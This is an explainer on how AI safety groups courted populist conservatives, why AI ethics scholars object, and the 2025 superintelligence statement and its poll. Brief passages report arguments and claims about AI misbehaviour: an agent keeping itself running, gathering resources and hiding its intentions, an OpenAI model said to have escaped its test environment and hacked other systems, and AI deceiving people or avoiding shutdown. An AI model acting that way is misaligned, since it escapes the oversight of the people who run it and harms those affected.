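# AI safety advocates' outreach to populist conservatives and the objections of AI ethics scholars

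## Who are the AI safety advocates, the AI ethics scholars and the populist conservatives?

Since 2025, several American groups that worry about catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have sought allies on the populist right. They have worked with Republican senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They also got Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign a 2025 statement proposing a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

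Some scholars and campaigners who study AI's effects on civil rights object to AI safety advocates allying with the populist right. The dispute is over whether the advocates gain enough from these allies to outweigh the drawbacks that the critics name. Two other conflicts shape the dispute. AI safety and AI ethics researchers were at odds for years before the outreach began, and the populists became potential allies because they had fallen out with the technology investors and executives in Donald Trump's coalition.

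### What each group fears, whom it blames and what it wants

AI safety advocates campaign mainly against catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced AI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the safety side's reasoning. Engineers can in principle build a machine vastly better than people at the abilities that matter for taking control of the world, and they may do so soon. Unless they take great care over its goals, the machine may pursue ends that conflict with human welfare. Greater intelligence would not correct this, because a very capable agent can have almost any goal. Almost any goal also gives such an agent reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Häggström concedes that the claim about goals is not literally proven, but he thinks the case is strong enough that ignoring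 it would be foolish.

Safety advocates mostly blame the dangers of AI on a race between companies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, one of the movement's best-known campaigning groups, describes an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or control. Advocates propose research on how to align AI with human values and, increasingly, limits on development. Smaller groups make this case in Washington, including the Alliance for Secure AI, run by the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, and the AI Policy Network, where Mark Beall handles government affairs. Their pitch covers more than extinction. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Steinhauser's colleague Peyton Hornberger divides AI sceptics' worries into long-term existential threats and acute harms, such as chatbots that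 worsen a child's mental health crisis.

AI ethics scholars study harms that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, one of the most prominent, co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when, according to TIME, she refused to take her name off a paper in which she and her co-authors traced the biases of large language models to a choice of speed over safety. Her co-authors included the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who later became chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

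These scholars blame the companies that build and deploy AI systems, and distrust talk of dangerous machines because it shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. DAIR (2023) wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, answer for their products' outputs, and stop exploiting workers. It also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants at "digital border walls", gig workers, and those who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI systems.

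Populist conservatives are the part of the American right that distrusts large technology companies and claims to speak for workers, families and churches. They include Bannon, Hawley, the former Georgia congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, and Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on Bannon's podcast. Their concerns include unemployment, harm to children and religious objections to AI. Steinhauser traces the religious objections to the belief that God made people in his image and gave them a place that nothing else should take. Allen told Woolf that he counted the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could take up.

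Populists blame a wealthy Silicon Valley elite and, often, its transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. They agree less about the remedy. Greene wanted to let states write their own rules. In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of the think tank American Compass points out that Hawley can denounce an ideology, and others a business model, without denouncing the technology, which he thinks politics can still steer.

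Populists are closer to the ethics scholars than to the safety advocates in whom they blame. Hawley complained in 2025 that AI, on its current course, "only entrenches the power of the people who are already the most powerful"; two years earlier, DAIR had listed the concentration of power in a few hands among AI's present harms. Gebru and her colleagues also accused the Future of Life Institute of holding the ideal that Hawley attacks, a future of "radically enhanced posthumans". But populists and ethics scholars disagree about whom to protect. DAIR's list of people who deserve a say begins with immigrants, whereas a columnist in The Japan Times (2025) named deportations and hostility to "wokeness" among the causes on which Trump's populists and technologists agree.

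### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Much of the quarrel is about money and attention. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, is a large funder of AI safety work and helped set its priorities. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* (2022), Gebru argued that the movement had misplaced priorities and that its influence on AI research had helped create the race to build harmful systems that safety advocates warned about.

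The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The organisers did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

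The letter's first footnote cited the paper over which Gebru lost her job at Google. Within days, Gebru and her co-authors replied through DAIR that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way: worker exploitation and mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They also pointed out that a footnote listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, as though its harms were hypothetical. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

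That charge is only partly fair. The drafters asked whether machines should spread propaganda and automate away jobs, and they proposed watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for AI-caused harm. DAIR's authors said they agreed with the watermarks. But the letter contains nothing about discrimination, whose data the companies took, or the industry's low-paid workers, the subjects its critics had spent their careers on.

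Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, worried about coalitions built around AI safety. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was writing just after Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech that grouped threats to humanity and threats to vulnerable groups together as "AI safety". He thought this was good politics but bad policy, and argued that it leaves reformers with audits and reporting requirements while surveillance and the decline of worker power continue. As a precedent, he cited the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which pursued racial equality through a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Murakawa argues that this shifted reformers from ending violence to modernising the police, and the prisons grew. Chen was criticising a Democratic administration, so an ethics scholar can distrust a broad safety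 coalition even when it includes no conservatives.

In answering the complaint about distraction, Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that the demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He also asked whether attention is a fixed pool. Headlines about extinction would then draw attention away from ethics, but ethics may gain overall if alarm about AI enlarges the pool. He cites two early studies from 2023. Grunewald tracked indicators of attention and funding after that spring's open letters and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who were first exposed to AI safety concerns then gave more support to work on ethics problems. Häggström calls neither study conclusive, and the release of GPT-4 that same spring could explain much of Grunewald's result. Neither study examines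 a political alliance, where ethics might lose a clause in a bill rather than a share of the headlines.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) distinguishes the stereotypes of AI ethics scholars and AI safety researchers from their real disagreements. In the stereotypes, ethics scholars care only about social harms and think the excitement about AI is hype, while safety researchers care only about extinction and think the problem is technical. According to the paper, the two camps do disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while ethics scholars think there is almost no chance of this in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their values. Safety work tends to prioritize the welfare of the greatest number,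 including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Both camps nonetheless believe that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

The disagreement about how likely a rogue superintelligence is matters most for any alliance. People who think it is a real prospect this decade can accept quite unpleasant partners to prevent it, while people who think it is a fantasy see only drawbacks in those partners. Some ethics scholars trace the whole concern to a cluster of ideologies that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call TESCREAL. Bristow and colleagues reply that a person can hold both valuable and objectionable ideas, and that critics should separate the two.

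Later counts of the research literature suggest that the camps mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers by how they treated the other field and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage with it substantively. Open confrontation appeared in only 32 papers, about 1.5 per cent of those in ethics and 0.3 per cent of those in safety, which fits Häggström's impression of who attacks whom. These small numbers are uncertain, because a language model did the sorting and its first scores matched the researchers' own only moderately. Resentment over resources has also lasted. One expert interviewed for *Studying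 People to Study AI* (2026) said of a conference meant to join the fields that "the safety groups have money and presence".

### The split between the tech right and the populists

In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues wrote that mainstream partisan politics had not yet entirely captured the argument about AI risk, because both sides had supporters on the left and the right. They warned that a culture war might change that, but a fight within the right came first.

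For years Republicans had attacked the large technology companies for hosting child abuse material, suppressing conservative speech and colluding with the Biden administration. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* recounts how Trump's second-term coalition then brought some of the richest people in the world together with working-class voters and religious conservatives. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who favour fast AI development and light regulation. A typical member is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and former Democrat who gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after Biden tried to regulate the industry, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute that wrote it, but Woolf places him with Andreessen,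 the investor Peter Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz, against Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

The two wings had already fought over visas for foreign engineers. Their disagreement about AI came into the open over the state-law moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed it inside Trump's budget bill, and Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote to Congress that they supported Trump's aim of AI dominance but could not accept losing their power to protect citizens. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to one. Bannon told The Daily Signal that the accelerationists, those who want AI developed as fast as possible, had by far the strongest coalition on paper, with roots in the White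 House, but that strength did not save the moratorium once governors and child-safety campaigners opposed it.

On 4 September 2025 the two wings met separately, a few blocks apart. Two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump at the White House, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg beside him, while Hawley and Bannon denounced AI from the stage of the National Conservatism Conference. Littlejohn, who described both events in WORLD, saw a "gaping chasm" between the wings. At a summit sponsored by Andreessen's firm, Vice-President J. D. Vance has called himself "a proud member" of both and said it was wrong to think a clash inevitable, the Hudson Institute reports.

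Individuals can also be divided between the camps. *Top conservative podcasters spar over the coming AI future*, from the partisan newsletter PolitiBrawl, describes a conversation in which Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, told Beck that America could not slow down because China would not wait. Beck compared AI to a nuclear weapon that several governments were racing to build without thinking about the consequences, but he also announced plans to use AI to double his staff.

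The right was still divided over AI in the autumn of 2026, as Smith's *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026) reported. The following week, Spokane Public Radio's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) described Bannon's agreement with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, according to the tabloid RadarOnline's *'Strap In'* (2026), and Bannon spoke of a "civil war" in the party. Carlson and Greene had by then stopped supporting Republican candidates, chiefly because of the war in Iran. Musk told an interviewer that he was not MAGA.

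## How did safety groups reach out to the populist right?

For most of the past decade, the donors behind AI safety did little to win over ordinary voters, conservative or otherwise. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and people trained with that money went on to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The movement's most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. To reach populist conservatives, safety groups needed messengers those voters already trusted and, in many cases, a different argument.

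### Hiring conservative organisers

Brendan Steinhauser, founder and chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican consultant who worked for school choice and in the early Tea Party, the small-government protest movement that began in 2009, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. In 2024 he and Mark Beall, now of the AI Policy Network, founded a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) to educate voters about AI. Beall planned to raise millions of dollars for it and keep it bipartisan.

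Steinhauser launched the Alliance in June 2025 as a nonprofit that speaks to the public and to policymakers. It campaigned against the state-law moratorium and later against Trump's December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It has also criticised Meta and OpenAI over harm to children. In March 2026 it opened JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job losses attributed at least partly to AI. The count had passed 127,000 by April, according to the Wikipedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the number is weak evidence of how many workers AI has replaced. Steinhauser also writes for conservative readers, and the Washington Examiner collects his articles on its *Brendan Steinhauser* page.

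Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the AI Policy Network concentrate on lawmakers. ARI pushes for AI safeguards and helped coordinate the opposition to the moratorium, according to Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms*. Beall told Woolf that he could not recall the technology industry suffering a similar defeat in recent years. Woolf describes both groups as bipartisan. He interviewed people from both, and from the Alliance, but does not say who funds any of them, so his account does not show how much they owe to donors like Moskovitz and Tallinn. Funding has already caused embarrassment for a similar campaign, Humans First. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, became its public face, but the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces its origins to effective altruists.

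### Buying advertisements and going on conservative programmes

The Alliance introduced itself with a six-figure advertising campaign in the Washington area on 30 June 2025, while the Senate was fighting over the moratorium. It made separate spots for the left and the right. *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) reported that the right-wing spot ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It opens with Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk on Cruz's podcast how likely it is that killer robots will annihilate humanity. Musk answers, "Likely 20 percent." Bannon then appears with a warning about technology companies and productivity. The Alliance kept extinction in the message but changed who delivered it. The spot also used footage of Cruz, a leading supporter of the moratorium, to argue against it.

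The Future of Life Institute spent much more and dropped extinction from its advertisements. Its "Protect What's Human" campaign, announced in February 2026, could cost up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The script that Hardin (2026) quotes in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* includes praise for the hands that built America and a statement that a machine cannot "teach a son right from wrong". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, talked about lost jobs, AI in "our most intimate spaces" and its influence on young people. The campaign also featured Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The institute aimed the advertisements at people of all parties, but it emphasized Trump voters' worries about their leaders' closeness to the technology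 industry. A month later, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

The institute also pays video creators. It has funded 30 projects since it started a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Paid videos can reach far more people than an advocacy group can alone. ControlAI, a British safety group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million from one paid collaboration. But the creators safety groups approach are mostly science educators and people who already post about AI, so their videos probably reach few of Bannon's listeners.

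Safety advocates reached populist conservatives by going on Steve Bannon's *War Room*. Bannon's colleague Joe Allen interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book describes how a superintelligent AI could eradicate humanity, and Soares did not have to soften that argument to get on the programme.

### Speaking at the National Conservatism Conference

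National conservatives want nation, family and religion to guide the right, and their annual conference attracts many of the intellectuals around Trump's government. At the September 2025 conference, nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology, Nguyen reported in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke on a panel called "AI and the American Soul". He calls himself a conservative and also takes part in effective altruists' discussions of AI risk. Miller first put the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction at well over 50 per cent. Because many people find extinction too speculative or too distant, he then turned to what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Californian developers. Machines would take every job, leaving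 husbands unable to support their families and everyone on welfare. People would prefer artificial partners to marriage, and developers who had given up on God would worship their own creation.

Miller asked for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, treaties to enforce it, and a campaign to shame developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He answered the fear that China would get there first by saying that the two countries were racing towards a cliff and that both would stop once they saw it. Many safety advocates would recognise these demands but be less comfortable with how he argued for them. He likened AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and told anyone worried about immigrants outbreeding the native population to consider how fast an AI can copy itself. Miller was appealing to his audience's hostility towards immigrants,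 who are among the people AI ethics scholars most want to protect.

Later that day Miller took the microphone at a panel on heroism and confronted Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He said its members were mostly secular, globalist transhumanists who wanted mass unemployment and saw humanity as a "bootloader", a small program that starts a larger one, for superintelligence. Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in human-level AI. But he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future, and described it as an American tool for enterprising people. According to Nguyen, hardly anyone else at the conference took Sankar's side.

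Other speakers raised different objections. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute rejected transhumanism in the opening speech, saying there could be "no such thing as a transhuman conservative". Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, attacked the argument that America must beat China, which he thought required people to give up a happier future for their children. He proposed an alliance with trade unions because of their long experience of technological change. WORLD reports that he also wanted the administration to set up channels in which the industry and the defenders of the family could negotiate. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI products for children, blamed the AI companies' business model. In his closing remarks Bannon granted that AI might have "tremendous upsides", but called it a "bottomless pit" and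 said he did not want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, deciding for Americans.

Josh Hawley gave the most developed version of the case against transhumanism. In the extracts that his office published as *ICYMI* (2025), he argues that the American republic rests on the worth of the common man and that transhumanists deny that worth, so the republic and transhumanism "cannot coexist". He does not mention extinction in these extracts, but he cites a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years, and Meta's internal rules, which had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. He asks for technical standards and for serious thought about requiring users to prove their age. He concludes that people are "creatures—not gods", and that their limits make them good and keep them free.

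Dean Ball, who led the writing of the White House's AI Action Plan, also spoke at the conference and was one of its few optimists. The day after it ended, he told Nguyen that conservatives' old suspicion of the industry was accurate, because he believed technology companies had colluded to silence them. But he thought people could discuss how to make chatbots safer for children only if that was their real aim, and not "a sort of religious war against technology." This is a fair objection to Miller's speech, since a person who has learned to see developers as apostates has no reason to settle for better safety testing.

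### Approaching pastors

White evangelicals make up roughly a quarter of American voters, and safety groups were working with their leaders before the conference. On 21 May 2025 the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter about AI. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists, and Fox News covered it.

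The text, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), flatters Trump as "the AI President" and as the world's leader by divine providence. Its signatories want AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", wording that any safety group could have used. They warn against a world in which nobody needs to work, and ask for an advisory council that includes people of faith. They also insist that America must win the AI race and say they do not want to slow AI down. By promoting the letter, the institute gained access to Trump's religious supporters, but it also associated itself with a position it had opposed in its own 2023 letter.

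Other groups built more lasting links with churches. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute backed a programme to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for dealing with AI's risks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). ARI publicised a letter in which 43 faith leaders from many denominations urged Congress not to override state AI laws. A religious coalition called Word & Wisdom led the effort, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*. Chris MacKenzie, ARI's vice-president of communications, said in Chow's *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (2025) that such letters matter because some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith".

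The Alliance for Secure AI introduced its own religious coalition in a video meeting in June 2026. On its *Virtual Convening* page, the Alliance promised that faith leaders would learn what the AI safety community was doing and how their congregations could help. In a draft of the coalition's website, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, the Alliance compares pastors to the prophet Ezekiel, whom God appointed as a watchman. It offers them sermon starters, a benediction and an eight-week study course, and assures them that joining does not mean endorsing a party or a platform. The draft lists Michael Grayston, a pastor in Austin, as a founding voice. When Chow met him in late 2025, he was worried about teenagers who confide in AI companions instead of friends and grow more isolated, a different fear from the one that brought most safety advocates into the field.

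The religious objections to AI did not originate with the safety groups. In January 2025 the Vatican warned that putting something human-made in God's place is idolatry, and that AI could be more seductive than the old idols because it appears to speak. Conservative Christians also had their own organisation, the Faith Family Technology network. Toscano and Brad Littlejohn run the network, which brings religious leaders, technologists and policy writers together every week. According to Chow, its members circulated letters against preemption, worked behind the scenes with the *War Room* team and helped shape Hawley's bill on AI companions. Safety groups could therefore join an existing campaign, and it is hard to say how much they contributed to its success.

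In an online discussion, *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, some effective altruists considered which religious message would work best, including presenting AI as the Antichrist. One doubted that this would appeal to anyone except evangelicals, but pointed out that there are 800 million to a billion of them. On the tech right, Peter Thiel has speculated in lectures that the Antichrist might instead exploit hostility to AI to gain political power.

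### How much do the two sides agree on?

By 2026 advocates had some evidence about the order in which to present their case. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups from July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. The sequence that worked with all of them began with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. Next came the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, and finally future catastrophes. The Alliance's first advertisement had opened with killer robots. Focus groups are small and the reactions may fade, but the result suggests that advocates can still talk about catastrophe if they leave it until the end.

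Joe Allen is an ally of the safety advocates, but his reasoning is far from theirs. His charge of blasphemy does not depend on AI threatening anyone's life. He told Salon that figures on the fringe of the right, such as the broadcaster Alex Jones, take the singularity "entirely too seriously". The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself uncontrollably. The dangers he described to The Daily Signal were chatbots that lure children into suicide or feed users' delusions, and drastic job losses if the technology keeps improving. He wants the states to "throw sand in the gears", which would please anyone who wants to slow AI down. But he does not think politics can solve the problem, and he expects the outcome to depend on what the public will accept.

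Safety advocates and populist conservatives agree most about what to oppose. Extinction, blasphemy and the loss of work are all reasons to stop companies from building superintelligence, and they were also reasons to reject the moratorium. The two sides disagree about what would count as a solution. A reliable method of controlling superintelligence would resolve much of the safety advocates' objection, but not Allen's. Moore and Rodriguez, by contrast, would welcome rapid development under wise supervision. An age limit on chatbots would meet one of Hawley's demands and ease some of Grayston's worries, but companies could still train ever larger models, which safety advocates fear most.

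Miller, who told a largely Christian audience that AI was a false god, calls himself an agnostic and does not oppose screening embryos for genetic traits. Other effective altruists asked him whether it was manipulative to speak as if he shared his listeners' fears. He replied that he objected to people who would welcome machines replacing humanity, and that too many atheists in AI safety had been so dismissive of religion that they could not reach believers. His defence is partly reasonable, because he does believe that superintelligence would be a disaster. But his listeners may have thought he also shared their faith and their objections to altering human nature.

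To try to settle some of these differences in person, the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive strategists and MAGA commentators. They learned who else was coming only when they entered the room, according to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Aguirre opened the meeting by arguing for AI as a tool that people control, with benefits such as new drugs and cancer treatments, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. The institute published the resulting principles in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and later brought more than 650 people to Washington to build on them.

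## What did Steve Bannon and other conservatives sign?

Bannon and Beck signed two texts that the Future of Life Institute organised. In October 2025 they joined a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. In March 2026 they endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer list of principles that came out of the New Orleans meeting. Neither text is a bill or obliges its signatories to do anything.

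### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the first text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement's single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". A short paragraph of context above it acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, then lists worries about superintelligence: economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security risks; and human extinction.

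The demand is both stronger and vaguer than the one in the institute's 2023 letter. That letter asked only for a pause and set GPT-4 as the threshold, so a company could tell whether it was complying. The 2025 prohibition has no end date, but it applies only to a kind of AI that nobody had built, and it includes no test for when a company has started to build it.

The number of signatures rose quickly and then almost stopped. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 by that evening. The institute reported almost 65,000 in its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, more than twice that of the 2023 letter. This included 5,000 people who had signed an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute invited anyone to sign, so the total mostly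 measures how far the publicity reached.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement (now dated March 2026 on its website), lists Bannon and Beck alongside two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. By the time of the newsletter, seven former members of Congress, from both parties, and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed.

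The Center for AI Safety, which organised a one-sentence extinction warning in 2023, called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. For the conservatives, signing also meant disagreeing with the White House. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. The article discloses that Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

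### What the signatories meant by it

A signature commits a person to very little. The text does not propose a law, an agency or a treaty, or specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support counts as strong. The institute said it aimed to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A signatory can share that opposition without sharing every worry in the context paragraph.

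The signatories disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same announcement that experts "want to ban it", and the newsletter's headline also used the word. The proposal would amount to a safety standard if researchers can solve the safety problem in a few years, and to a permanent ban if they never solve it.

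Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he thought would require scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. On this reading, people might eventually build superintelligence after a period of prohibition.

Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous, "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". A consensus among computer scientists could answer his safety objection but not his moral one. The actor Stephen Fry, who is not an evangelical, also left little room for lifting the prohibition. He thought superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, so the safety condition could never be met. The historian Yuval Noah Harari agreed with Moore that superintelligence was unnecessary. The disagreement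 over whether to delay superintelligence or abandon it therefore does not follow the divide between left and right.

Hardin's announcement includes no comment from Bannon, Beck or Hinton. At the National Conservatism Conference a few weeks earlier, Bannon had objected to letting people in Silicon Valley decide for Americans. For someone who distrusts the people who would own a superintelligence, public buy-in is the condition that matters, and Bannon might not accept an assurance of safety from the same industry. Beck's comparison of AI to a nuclear weapon is much closer to the scientists' fear. His plan to use AI in his own business is also consistent with the text, because the prohibition would not cover existing tools. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including the possibility that machines more intelligent than people will take control. He fears that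 nobody could own a superintelligence in any meaningful sense.

The text accommodates these views because it requires both scientific consensus and public support before the prohibition can be lifted. A public that agreed with Moore could keep the prohibition in place even if scientists reached a consensus, and a public that wanted superintelligence would still have to wait for the scientists.

### The poll released with the statement

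The institute published a poll at the same time. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before asking about superhuman AI, the firm described it to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks and can, for example, "outmaneuver human organizations". The description added that many AI researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks, and ended by mentioning both the "enormous benefits" that proponents promise and the "extreme risks" that critics fear.

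Thirty per cent of those surveyed thought superhuman AI should never be developed. A further 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent as ambiguous, and another 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The institute presented these results more favourably than they deserve. The 64 per cent who wanted either no superhuman AI or only safe superhuman AI is a fair total, but it includes the 30 per cent who said "never", which is stricter than the statement. The institute also announced that only 5 per cent supported "the current status quo of unregulated development", a figure that Fortune repeated. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) shows that this 5 per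 cent had chosen development "as quickly as possible". About twice as many chose normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Tegmark went further and said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who was ambiguous or unsure as an opponent.

Other answers suggest that respondents agreed quite readily with whatever sounded sensible. They rated several approaches to development separately, and 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52 per cent also supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among high scorers on its knowledge test, 72 per cent rejected developing superhuman AI under current conditions,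 compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But the test included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who had accepted the safety advocates' arguments would do well on those questions, which may explain part of the link.

Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among both Republicans and Democrats, and the people who rejected superhuman AI under current conditions had about the same ideological mix as adults overall. The minority who favoured pressing ahead leaned Republican, at 47 per cent. Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, 29 per cent of conservatives and 31 per cent of Republican women said nobody, compared with one in five adults overall.

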